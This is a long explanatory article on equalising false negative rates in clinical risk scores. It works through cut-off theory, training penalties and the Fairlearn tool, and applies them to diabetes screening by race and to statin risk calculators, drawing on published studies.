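No cut-off can separate 50 people at 40% risk from the other 450 at the same risk. To reach parity at 20%, the clinic would have to draw lots, giving each of the 500 a 10% chance of being refused a test. Parity at 11.1% would also require a lottery, giving each person at 5% risk in group A a 44% chance of a test. Without lotteries, the clinic could equalise the two rates only by testing everybody or nobody.

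The lotteries are necessary because many people have exactly the same risk score. If scores are spread finely enough, each group's curve passes through every possible target and the clinic can use an ordinary cut-off. Hardt and colleagues made the same point about equal opportunity, which needs no randomness as long as the curves are continuous. Scores that add up a few whole-number points are more likely to require a lottery than scores from a regression on many measurements.

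Equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, usually needs lotteries even when scores are smooth. Hardt and colleagues explain why with ROC curves. A group's ROC curve plots its sensitivity against its false positive rate, with one point for each cut-off. As the cut-off falls, the point moves from the bottom left corner, where the clinic tests nobody, to the top right, where it tests everybody. A higher curve means the score is better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

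Equal opportunity requires a point at the same height on each group's curve, and the clinic can always find one. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and their curves may meet only at the corners. If so, the clinic can choose at random between two cut-offs for a group, which puts that group on the straight line between two points of its curve. Further randomness can move a group below its curve but not above it, so the group with the higher curve has to come down to the lower one.

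In the two-group clinic, group B has the higher curve. The best policy with equalised odds leaves group A unchanged, so nobody there gains. In group B, it refuses a test to about 62 people at 40% risk and gives one to about 96 people at 5% risk, which worsens the group's error rates until they match group A's. The policy results in a loss of 234 units, about twice the smallest loss possible under equal opportunity.

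Lotteries are unnecessary if the groups' curves coincide, even when the same point on the curve corresponds to a different cut-off in each group. Hardt and colleagues call these "matching" curves. The example with cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.30 comes close, because the 0.30 cut-off brought the second group's false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points of the first group's 26.7%.

Hardt and colleagues also compared the costs for a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for all races, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalised odds. A clinic's losses depend on different risks and stakes, but equal opportunity can never cause greater losses than equalised odds, because it imposes one fewer condition.

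### Why separate cut-offs are the cheapest way to parity

The argument for group-specific cut-offs is that, of all policies that equalise false negative rates, they reduce total benefit the least. Other policies can also equalise the rates. For example, a clinic could find 80% of the sick in one group with a careful score and 80% in the other by testing people at random.

Suppose a clinic tests eight people in group B who each have a 5% risk of disease, but doesn't test another member of the group whose risk is 40%. Testing the eight finds 0.4 sick people on average, and so would testing the one. If the clinic tested that person instead of the eight, its false negative rate would stay the same on average, and it would do seven fewer tests. Any policy that tests lower-risk people ahead of higher-risk people in the same group can be improved in this way. The best policy therefore ranks the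 people in each group by risk and tests everyone above a cut-off.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved a theorem of this type in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). It covers demographic parity, demographic parity among people with similar "legitimate" risk factors, and equal false positive rates. Under each constraint, the policy with the greatest total benefit uses risk cut-offs that differ between groups. In the second case, the cut-offs also depend on the legitimate factors. The theorem does not directly cover equal false negative rates, but it extends to them if one swaps sick with healthy and offer with no offer.

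The same paper estimated the effects of equalising false positive rates in the Broward County data, for rules that detain 30% of defendants. Compared with a common cut-off, equal rates raised violent crime among released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the common cut-off. So group-specific cut-offs are the best policy only for someone who has already decided to equalise the rates.

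*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) confirms that when sensitivity must be equal across groups, the optimal rule makes offers to the higher-risk members of each group. If positive predictive values must be equal instead, it can be optimal to choose the people *below* a cut-off in some group, so that its riskiest members receive no offer.

A decision-maker may also accept a small gap in false negative rates. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) suggests a tolerance that limits the gap to a set amount. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that cut-offs remain optimal when a rule only limits the gap. In the two-group clinic, a tolerance of five percentage points would reduce the extra tests in group A from 222 to 97. When risks are spread continuously, a tolerance avoids proportionally more of the loss, because the first people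 whose decisions change are close to the break-even risk and lose almost nothing, while later changes affect people further from it, who lose more.

### The least costly target

The procedure leaves the target rate open. For continuous risks, the least costly target follows from the net-benefit model in a few steps.

Write b for the break-even risk, S for the number of sick people in a group and t for the group's cut-off. Suppose the clinic raises the target rate by a tiny amount ε. In each group it now has to miss εS more sick people. The patients at the cut-off have risk t, so the clinic must withdraw 1/t offers to miss one more sick person, and εS/t offers altogether. Each of those offers was worth an amount proportional to t − b, which is negative if the cut-off is below the break-even risk. Adding up the groups, the change in total benefit is proportional to

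sum of S × (t − b)/t = sum of S × (1 − b/t)

At the best target, a tiny change in either direction makes no difference, so this sum is zero. Rearranging gives

b = (sum of S) / (sum of S/t)

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the groups' cut-offs, weighted by their numbers of sick people. **At the least costly target, this mean equals the break-even risk.**

At a cut-off of 5%, the clinic does 1/0.05 = 20 tests to find one more sick person. A break-even risk of 10% means that finding a sick person is worth up to 10 tests. The clinic can do more than 10 tests per additional sick person found in one group and fewer in another, but the condition requires the average across groups, weighted by the number of sick people in each, to be 10.

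An example with two new groups confirms the result. Each has 1,000 people, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 60% in group C and from 0 to 20% in group D. Group C has 300 sick people and group D has 100. With an even spread, a group's false negative rate is (cut-off ÷ highest risk)². At the common cut-off of 10%, the clinic misses 2.8% of sick people in group C and 25% in group D. The table gives the cost of three targets, in the same units as before.

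| Target rate | Cut-off in C | Cut-off in D | Average tests per extra case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 4% | 12.5 | 93 |
| 6.25% | 15% | 5% | 10 | 83 |
| 9% | 18% | 6% | 8.3 | 93 |

The loss is smallest where the average is 10, as the condition requires. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) gives a formula for the cut-offs that maximise accuracy under equal opportunity. Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, so its break-even risk is 50%. The harmonic mean of the formula's two cut-offs, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is also exactly 50%.

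The cut-off therefore also moves further for the group with fewer sick people, when the move is measured in tests per extra case. Group D has a third as many sick people as group C, and its cut-off moves from 10 tests to 20, three times as far as group C's move from 10 to 6.7. On the risk scale, both cut-offs happen to move by five percentage points, so the rule does not always hold there.

The condition assumes that the groups include people at every level of risk near the cut-offs. This is not true in the two-group clinic, where the target with the smallest loss is the false negative rate that group B already had.

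### Penalties during training

Developers can also pursue equal false negative rates while they build the score, by adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows with the gap between the groups' rates, so training makes the gap smaller but also makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Penalising the gap between groups' false negative rates during training is difficult because the rates jump whenever a sick person's estimated risk crosses the cut-off, while most training methods rely on smooth changes. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, warn that this can make training on large datasets difficult or even impossible. Their method, FairBayes, first estimates each person's risk in the usual way, then searches for cut-offs that bring the gap within a chosen limit. If a hospital later wants a smaller gap, it only has to repeat the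 search, whereas with a penalty it would normally have to retrain the model.

A penalty is also harder to inspect than group-specific cut-offs, which a hospital has to write down. With a penalty, the hospital can apply a single cut-off and appear to treat everyone alike, but the training may have raised or lowered one group's scores to shrink the gap in false negative rates. The scores may then no longer be calibrated, so a doctor who reads "10%" could be misled about the patient's risk.

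The proof that separate cut-offs are best assumes accurate risk estimates, which is an argument for penalties. Hardt and colleagues showed that cut-offs give nearly optimal results when the score is nearly optimal, but this guarantee does not extend to poor scores. Sakata and Fukuchi say that post-processing often loses more accuracy than penalties do. Their remedy is to train the model so that changing the cut-offs later loses less accuracy, and in their experiments this did about as well as penalties or better. They mostly studied demographic parity, so the size of the advantage may differ for false negative rates.

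Penalties and cut-offs can also lead to the same rule. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), which largely replaces the earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues, presents three methods that aim for the optimal fair policy: resampling the training data, weighting errors differently in each group during training, and adjusting the cut-offs afterwards.

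No method is clearly best in practice. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) tried all three kinds of method on models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. The methods narrowed particular gaps, but they often raised error rates in other subgroups or made the model worse overall.

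### The Fairlearn threshold optimiser

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, automates the method of Hardt and colleagues. Its threshold optimiser tries many cut-offs for each group on a finished model and keeps the combination that scores best on a chosen objective while equalising a chosen rate, such as the false negative rate. Hospital researchers have used the tool, including Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues (2024) in *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery*.

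The user guide has an example that predicts hospital readmission among patients with diabetes, with equal sensitivity for women and men. The tool flags every woman with a score above 0.110, and flags women between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of 37%, so two women with the same score of 0.10 could get different results by chance. For men, it flags everyone above 0.104 and almost nobody below. The tool randomises because the data contain a finite number of scores, so a single fixed cut-off for each group may not make the sensitivities exactly equal.

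Equalised odds can require much more randomisation. In the guide's example with race groups, the tool ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients and instead flags each of them at random with a probability of 51.1%. The model was best at separating Asian patients with the outcome from those without it, so the tool had to replace more of their predictions with random ones to match the other groups. The guide warns that this is "leveling down" and that randomised results are unacceptable in some settings.

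The tool's results also depend on the objective the user gives it. The readmission example with women and men maximises balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Without a fairness constraint, balanced accuracy is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate, regardless of how harmful a missed case or a needless intervention is. A clinic that wants to achieve parity with the least harm should instead maximise net benefit at its own break-even risk.

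### Few sick people, uncertain rates

A group's false negative rate depends only on its sick members, who may be few even in a large group. In a group of 2,000 patients with a base rate of 2%, about 40 are sick. If the score misses eight of them, the false negative rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) from 10.5% to 34.8%. With 80 missed cases among 400 sick people, the interval would still run from 16.4% to 24.2%.

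The cut-off is just as uncertain. For a target of 20%, the hospital would set it between the eighth and ninth lowest scores among the 40 sick people. But the cut-off that would miss 20% of the sick in the wider population could plausibly lie between the fourth and fourteenth lowest scores. If those two scores are far apart, a handful of past patients may determine whether many people are offered tests.

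Chance can also create the gap that the hospital wants to close. If the false negative rate is really 20% in both groups, and the hospital has records of 40 sick people from one and 400 from the other, it would see a gap of at least 10 percentage points about one time in eight. If it then adjusted the cut-offs to close that gap, it would make the underlying rates unequal.

Hardt and colleagues assume that the decision-maker, a lender in their case, knows how scores and outcomes are distributed in each group. This is reasonable with 300,000 credit records. To estimate a false negative rate of about 20% to within five percentage points either way, a hospital needs data on roughly 250 sick people from the group. If 2% of the group is sick, that requires records for about 12,500 members.

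Smaller groups usually have fewer sick people, so their false negative rates are the hardest to estimate. The target with the lowest loss also changes the number of tests per extra case found the most in these same groups.

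## Diabetes screening in the United States

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, worked out which cut-offs would equalise false negative rates if American doctors used a risk score to decide whom to test for type 2 diabetes. Under those cut-offs, doctors would test fewer Asian patients and more White patients, even though diabetes is more common among Asian patients.

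### The data and the 1.5% cut-off

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used data from the 2011 to 2018 rounds of NHANES, a national health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. Their sample included about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 and excluded pregnant women and people with a very low or very high body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Participants counted as having diabetes if the survey's blood test showed it or if a doctor had ever diagnosed it. The model estimates a person's risk of having diabetes now from age, BMI, and race or ethnicity.

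In *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) drew on official advice to set the cut-off of 1.5%. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommended testing adults aged 35 to 70 with a BMI of 25 or more. Aggarwal and colleagues estimated that 1.4% of White 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, who only just meet both conditions, have diabetes. If the task force's thresholds are right for White adults, the break-even risk is about 1.5%.

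At the same age and BMI, 3.8% of Asian, 3.5% of Black and 3.0% of Hispanic Americans have diabetes. So a screening rule with one age and one BMI for everybody requires minority patients to reach a higher risk than White patients before they are screened. Aggarwal and colleagues calculated the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each group reach the same risk as White adults with a BMI of 25. It was 20 for Asian Americans, 18.5 for Hispanic Americans and below 18.5 for Black Americans.

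These are different cut-offs for BMI but the same cut-off for risk, and the two are easy to confuse. *Tailoring diabetes screening by race, ethnicity may lead to earlier diagnosis* (2022), a news item from the American College of Physicians, describes the lower BMI cut-offs as needed to identify the same proportion of people with diabetes as among White Americans, which would be equal sensitivity. Aggarwal and colleagues instead matched the risk of patients at the cut-off.

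### Cut-offs of 0.9% and 2.5%

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that if doctors tested every patient with a diabetes risk of at least 1.5%, they would miss 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients among those who have diabetes. To bring both rates to 0.7%, doctors would have to test White patients at a risk of 0.9% or higher and Asian patients only at a risk of 2.5% or higher.

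| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a risk above 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| False negative rate at 1.5% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Cut-off that gives equal rates | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| False negative rate at that cut-off | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Missed per 1,000 people with diabetes, before | 17 | under 1 |
| Missed per 1,000 people with diabetes, after | 7 | 7 |

The original gap is a case of infra-marginality. About a quarter of White patients have a risk below the 1.5% cut-off, and a few of them turn out to have diabetes. Only 7% of Asian patients are below the cut-off, so there are few people whose diabetes could be missed.

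With the new cut-offs, a White patient with a risk of 1% gets a test and an Asian patient with a risk of 2.4% doesn't. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that the policy harms some people in both groups, because the White patient gets a test whose expected drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and the Asian patient misses a test with an expected net benefit.

### Tests per case found

At a break-even risk of 1.5%, finding one case is worth about 67 tests. The White patients whom parity adds have risks between 0.9% and 1.5%. At 1.2%, the middle of that range, finding one case takes about 83 tests. The Asian patients whom parity drops have risks between 1.5% and 2.5%, and at 2% finding one case takes only 50 tests.

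Suppose doctors test 50 fewer Asian patients and miss one more case of diabetes, but test 83 more White patients and find one more case. They find the same number of cases overall and test 33 more people.

Nationally, parity would increase the total number of cases found, because White adults far outnumber Asian adults and the additional cases found among White adults would exceed those missed among Asian adults. A supporter could reasonably count this as a benefit. However, the gain would come entirely from lowering the White cut-off, and raising the Asian cut-off would not help find any more cases. Doctors who want to find more cases could lower the White cut-off and leave the Asian one alone, or lower both.

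The break-even risk is uncertain. Aggarwal and colleagues' estimate of 1.4% for White adults at the edge of the guideline has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 2.0%, and the task force may have set its threshold in the wrong place. If finding a case were worth 110 tests, the break-even risk would be about 0.9%. The lower cut-off for White patients would then be right, but the Asian cut-off of 2.5% would be even further above the break-even risk. As long as the test benefits sick patients equally in both groups, no single break-even risk can justify both changes.

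### Leaving race out of the score

Many hospitals would rather not use race. A score based only on age and BMI gives an Asian patient and a White patient of the same age and build the same estimate, although the Asian patient is more likely to have diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. The race-blind risk estimate is 1.15%, so the patient isn't tested, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. For a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, the race-blind estimate is 1.9% and the actual rate is 1.3%, so this patient gets a test that isn't worth having.

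In the study's sample, doctors using the race-blind score would not test nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit. They would also test about 9% of White patients even though testing would leave those patients worse off on balance.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied the same question with a smaller sample from the same survey. Their screening rates differ from those above, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

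| | Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | Corbett-Davies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the sample | about 18,000 | about 15,000 |
| White patients above 1.5% | 76% | 69% |
| Asian patients above 1.5% | 93% | 81% |
| Cut-offs that equalise the share tested (White, Asian) | about 1% and 2.5% | 1% and 2.2% |
| Error rates reported at 1.5% (White, Asian) | false negative: 1.7% and under 0.1% | false positive: 67% and 79% |

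Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated that a cut-off of 1.5% on the race-blind score works like a cut-off of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. These are close to the cut-offs of 0.9% and 2.5% that equalise false negative rates in the larger sample. A hospital that removes race from its score to avoid treating patients differently by race would therefore make similar decisions to one that keeps race and sets separate cut-offs to equalise false negative rates. Both hospitals would test too few Asian patients.

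The resemblance can mislead anyone who uses false negative rates to audit a score. With effective cut-offs of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients, the race-blind score would probably miss similar shares of diabetes cases in the two groups, so it would look fairer than the accurate score. Checking calibration would reveal the fault. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a race-blind score of 1% corresponds to an actual diabetes rate of about 0.5% among White patients and 1.6% among Asian patients.

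A race-blind model can remain miscalibrated by race even when it uses more information about each patient. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found this in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using a model that also included waist circumference, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and several other facts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, no race-blind rule can be the best available if race adds information about risk (Theorem 10).

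*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) similarly found that a diabetes model that left out ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian and Black patients and gave Asian patients less net benefit. Even so, using a prediction model was better for every ethnic group than treating everyone as low-risk.

### How much is at stake

A misplaced cut-off can do real but small harm. Coots and colleagues compared diabetes risk scores with and without race, counting each test as a loss of 1 unit and each case found as a gain of 70 units. They found that most people get the same decision from both scores, and that the rest are close to the cut-off, where testing is only slightly better or worse than not testing.

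| | Same decision with and without race | Average gain per person from using race, in units of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 0.077 |
| White | 93% | 0.016 |
| Hispanic | 96% | 0.0005 |
| Black | 97% | 0.0004 |

If a test costs $100, including time off work and other burdens, the gain from using race averages nearly $8 per Asian adult and less than $2 per White adult. Coots and colleagues conclude that a health system with good reasons to avoid using race, such as keeping patients' trust, might accept the loss of this gain.

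Their argument concerns race-blind scores, but a rough calculation suggests that it also applies to parity. At a break-even risk of 1.5%, a White patient with a risk of 1.2% loses 0.2 units by having the test, and an Asian patient with a risk of 2% loses 0.33 units by not having it. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' sample, about 9% of White patients have risks between roughly 1% and 1.5%, and about 8% of Asian patients have risks between 1.5% and roughly 2.5%. Parity would therefore cost an average of about $2 per White adult and $3 per Asian adult across each group.

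Fewer than one in ten people in each group bear the whole loss, so the average understates how much they lose. An Asian patient with a risk just under 2.5% loses about $67 in expected benefit. The few who have diabetes and go untested lose the full value of an early diagnosis, or $7,000 in Coots and colleagues' units.

The case for parity in false negative rates is also weaker because little is at stake. At the common cut-off, more than 98% of White patients and nearly all Asian patients with diabetes are already offered a test. The unfairness that parity would remove affects about 16 in every 1,000 people with diabetes. A health system that leaves race out of its decisions to keep patients' trust also has no reason to adopt group-specific cut-offs, because doctors would have to tell two patients with the same risk that race determines which of them gets a test.

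Other diseases give mixed results. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, repeated the race-blind comparison for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and in each case at least 95% of people would get the same decision. But the error rates under a common cut-off can be much further apart than in diabetes. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, looked at lung cancer screening with a cut-off of 2%:

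| | False negative rate at 2% | Cut-off that brings the rate to about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

Under parity, doctors would find many more of the Hispanic people with lung cancer by scanning people whose risk is well below the current 2% cut-off. Black patients, who have the highest rates of the disease, would again face the strictest cut-off, though it would rise only to 2.3%. The data come from a trial in which about 90% of participants were White, so the rates for smaller groups are less certain.

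The finding that leaving race out of the score does little harm also depends on having enough tests. Coots and colleagues imagine that budget cuts limit testing to the riskiest half of Americans, which would put the diabetes cut-off at about 6%. Everyone near that cut-off would gain a lot from a test. They estimate that using race in the score would then help minority patients about ten times as much as it does at a cut-off of 1.5%.

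### Few cases and broad categories

The false negative rates in the diabetes example are based on very few missed cases. ACP reports that Aggarwal and colleagues' sample, from the same survey years, included 2,658 Asian adults and 6,319 White adults. Corbett-Davies and colleagues put the share with diabetes at 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among White Americans. This implies about 290 Asian and 570 White participants with diabetes, ignoring survey weights. A false negative rate of 0.7% would then mean missing about two Asian participants and four White ones.

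The published figures are also not fully consistent. About 8% of Asian patients have estimated risks between 1.5% and roughly 2.5%. If those estimates are right, 800 of every 10,000 Asian adults are in this range, and at least 12 of them have diabetes. A cut-off of 2.5% would therefore miss at least 12 of the 1,100 cases among the 10,000, or 1.1%, before counting anyone below 1.5%. The reported false negative rate is 0.7%, but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

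So a hospital shouldn't copy the cut-offs of 0.9% and 2.5%. The direction of the gap between them is more certain, because it follows from the much larger share of White patients below 1.5%.

"Asian" is also a broad label, which in NHANES covers people with origins in the Far East, Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* compared about 90,000 Chinese, Filipino and South Asian members of a Northern California health plan, aged 45 to 64, with 283,110 White members. Diabetes was more common in the Asian groups than among White adults in every weight category, and most common among Filipino and South Asian adults. Aggarwal and colleagues had too few participants to study such differences.

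A score can be calibrated for Asian patients as a whole and still underestimate the risk of Filipino patients and overestimate that of Chinese patients. The higher cut-off would then do the most harm to the people whose risk the score understates. Suppose a Filipino patient has an estimated risk of 2.4% and an actual risk of 3.5%. The patient would still get a test at the common cut-off, but with a cut-off of 2.5% would miss a test worth more than twice its cost.

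### Diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes

NHANES gives all participants the same blood test, but most hospitals have only their own records, which show diabetes once a doctor has diagnosed it. ACP reports that 27.6% of Asian Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 22.8% of Black Americans and 12.5% of White Americans. A score trained on doctors' diagnoses will therefore underestimate risk, and more so in minority groups, a problem called label bias.

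Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested this by training a second model only on doctors' diagnoses. It used the same three predictors, including race. Its estimates were too low for every group and furthest off for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers suggest that unequal access to doctors is part of the reason.

The undiagnosed shares roughly indicate the size of the error. If each group's share were the same at every level of risk, a score of 1.5% would mean an actual risk of about 1.7% for a White patient and about 2.1% for an Asian patient. A hospital using such a score would have to set a lower cut-off for Asian patients to apply one standard of risk, the opposite of what equal false negative rates require in this example.

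Hospital records also distort false negative rates, because a patient with diabetes who is never tested or diagnosed counts as healthy rather than as a missed case. A group with more undiagnosed diabetes can therefore look well served. A hospital that used these rates to set its cut-offs would be relying on the least complete part of its records.

The combined label of blood test or diagnosis also has a weakness, because it includes people who already know they have diabetes and would learn nothing new from a screening test. If the undiagnosed shares again hold at every level of risk, doctors would find a new case in about one in 530 White patients and one in 240 Asian patients among those with an estimated risk of 1.5% and no diagnosis. On this measure, a test is about twice as useful for an Asian patient as for a White patient with the same estimated risk. This is a further reason not to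 raise the cut-off for Asian patients, and it suggests that even the common cut-off may be too high for them compared with White patients.

### What screening guidelines do

Neither of the main American guidelines is designed to equalise false negative rates. The task force's 2021 guidance is based on age and BMI rather than a risk score. The task force advises doctors to consider testing at an earlier age in groups with higher rates of diabetes, including Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans, and says a BMI of 23 may be a suitable cut-off for Asian Americans. These adjustments move towards a common cut-off on risk, but 23 is still higher than the BMI of 20 that Aggarwal and colleagues calculated.

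The evidence for the benefit of testing is weaker than an exact break-even risk suggests. The USPSTF found two randomised trials of diabetes screening, with about 25,000 participants in total. Neither showed fewer deaths after roughly ten years, though the follow-up may have been too short. The task force still judged, with moderate certainty, that screening has a moderate net benefit, partly because changing diet and exercise can delay diabetes in people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but below the level for diabetes.

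The American Diabetes Association's 2023 criteria are broader. They recommend testing everyone from the age of 35, and younger adults who are overweight and have another risk factor, such as belonging to a racial or ethnic minority. O'Brien, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical performance and health equity implications*, applied these criteria to 5,287 NHANES participants without a diagnosis of diabetes and found that 83% of adults would qualify. The criteria would miss 2.0% of Asian and 5.4% of White adults with prediabetes or diabetes, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall, and O'Brien and colleagues thought them too small to matter much for health equity. The criteria miss few people because they are so broad, and about 73% of adults with neither condition would also qualify for a test.

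An older guideline had the opposite gap, missing a larger share of Black and Hispanic patients than of White patients. In 2015 the task force recommended testing adults aged 40 to 70 who were overweight or obese. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening* followed patients of community health centres and found that these criteria identified 54.5% of White patients who developed prediabetes or diabetes, 50.3% of Black patients and 37.7% of Hispanic patients. More of the minority patients developed the condition at a normal weight or before the age of 40.

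In this case the unequal false negative rates reflected a real fault. With a single BMI cut-off for everyone, minority patients had to be at higher risk than White patients before they were tested, as Aggarwal and colleagues' estimates confirm for the later guideline. But matching the rates would have been a poor way to decide how far to correct this. On Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' figures, if doctors lowered the cut-off for Asian patients only until the false negative rates matched, they would still be refusing tests to Asian patients at risks for which they test White patients.

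## Heart disease prevention and hospital programmes

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a good test case for equal error rates because American doctors already prescribe them using risk cut-offs. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association ask doctors to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease. Their 2019 guidelines recommend that doctors consider a statin when the risk is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin when it is above 20%. Doctors may also consider a statin in some circumstances when the risk is between 5% and 7.5%.

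According to *The Meaning of Thresholds* (Foryciarz, 2021), the lower cut-off of 7.5% is the risk above which a statin does more good than harm for people without diabetes, existing cardiovascular disease or raised LDL cholesterol. A calculator that overstates or understates risk therefore changes who gets the drug, even if every doctor follows the guidelines exactly.

### Three versions of one calculator

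A team at Stanford University tested how equalised odds would affect such a calculator. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes the study, which used data on more than 25,000 people aged 40 to 79 from six American cohort studies that ran at various times between 1971 and 2014. None had a history of heart attack or stroke, and none was taking a statin at the first examination. The team compared Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men.

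The team built three versions of the calculator. The ordinary model was a regression on the usual predictors, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, sex and race. For the recalibrated model, the team corrected the ordinary model's scores in each group, using the outcomes of a separate set of patients. The team trained the equalised-odds model with a penalty for gaps between the groups in false negative and false positive rates at the 7.5% and 20% risk cut-offs.

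| | Ordinary model | Recalibrated model | Equalised-odds model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk of people with a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Actual risk of people with a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Spread of the error across groups, at 7.5% | 0.4 points | under 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Spread of the error across groups, at 20% | 1.6 points | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

The spread is the standard deviation across the four groups, in percentage points.

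The guidelines set cut-offs of 7.5% risk for considering statins and 20% for high-intensity statins. A doctor who applied them with the equalised-odds model would start to consider statins at an actual risk of about 4% and high-intensity statins at about 44%. The 44% is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%), but even the bottom of that range is far above 20%.

In effect, the model compressed actual risks between 4% and 44% into scores between 7.5% and 20%, so patients with risks of 5% and 40% would both look like intermediate cases. It still ranked patients almost as well as the ordinary model, with an AUC of 0.822 against 0.827, so checking only the AUC would not have revealed the problem.

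The penalty reduced some of the gaps between groups. At the 7.5% cut-off, the spread in false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. This is probably partly because the penalty pushed error rates towards their limits. If a model flags nearly everyone at the lower cut-off, every group's false negative rate is close to zero, so the groups can't differ much. The same is true of false positive rates if the model flags hardly anyone at the upper cut-off.

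Most of the damage was common to all four groups, so the study is better evidence against training penalties than against group-specific cut-offs, which do not change the scores.

Recalibration instead widened the spread in false negative rates at the 7.5% cut-off from 2.0 to 3.8 points, even though it made scores at that level more accurate. An auditor who looked only at false negative rates would have concluded that recalibration made the calculator worse. Stanford HAI reports that the team concluded the equalised-odds calculator would have led to more over-prescribing and more under-prescribing of statins than the recalibrated one.

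Recalibration does not always improve a model. Among Black men with a score of 20%, the actual risk was 16.7% under the ordinary model and 27.1% after recalibration, so the correction turned an overestimate into a larger underestimate. The team had only 2,562 people for recalibrating all four groups, and few of them had high scores. The team suggests leaving a model alone if it is already well calibrated at the cut-offs that matter.

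The team knew which participants later had a heart attack or stroke, but no doctor used any of the three models to treat them. The findings on prescribing are therefore projections from calibration and error rates, not observed effects on health.

### Net benefit in insurance records

Stephen Pfohl, one of the researchers on the statin study, had earlier tried to build a fairer heart-risk model. Matos and colleagues describe how he and his co-authors used the records of more than 250,000 patients and adversarial learning, a technique that trains one model to produce scores from which a second model can't predict a patient's group. The aim was to give similar scores to sick people in different groups, and likewise to healthy people. Among people who went on to have cardiovascular disease, the method cut the difference between men's and women's scores by almost two thirds on the team's measure,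 but it barely changed the differences between racial groups.

That result showed that training could shrink a gap, but not whether any patient would be better off. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, using insurance claims for about 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They compared groups by race, ethnicity and sex, and also looked at patients with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

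To calculate net benefit they had to estimate how much good a statin does. They assumed that a moderate-intensity statin lowers LDL cholesterol by 43%, and that each reduction of 1 mmol/L cuts the risk of cardiovascular disease by 22%. With an average LDL level of 3.01 mmol/L, this gives

1 − 0.78^(3.01 × 0.43) = 27.5%

So a statin prevents just over a quarter of the events that would otherwise happen, whatever the patient's starting risk. The harm of taking the drug is the same for everyone. If 7.5% is the break-even risk, that harm must be equivalent to 27.5% of 7.5%, or about 21 events per 1,000 people treated. The consequences for groups of 1,000 patients are:

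| Ten-year risk | Events without statins | Events prevented | Gain after subtracting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 42 | 12 | −9 |
| 7.5% | 75 | 21 | 0 |
| 15% | 150 | 41 | +21 |

The top row corresponds to patients whom the earlier study's equalised-odds calculator would have placed at the 7.5% cut-off. On these assumptions, treating 1,000 of them would do as much harm as nine extra heart attacks or strokes.

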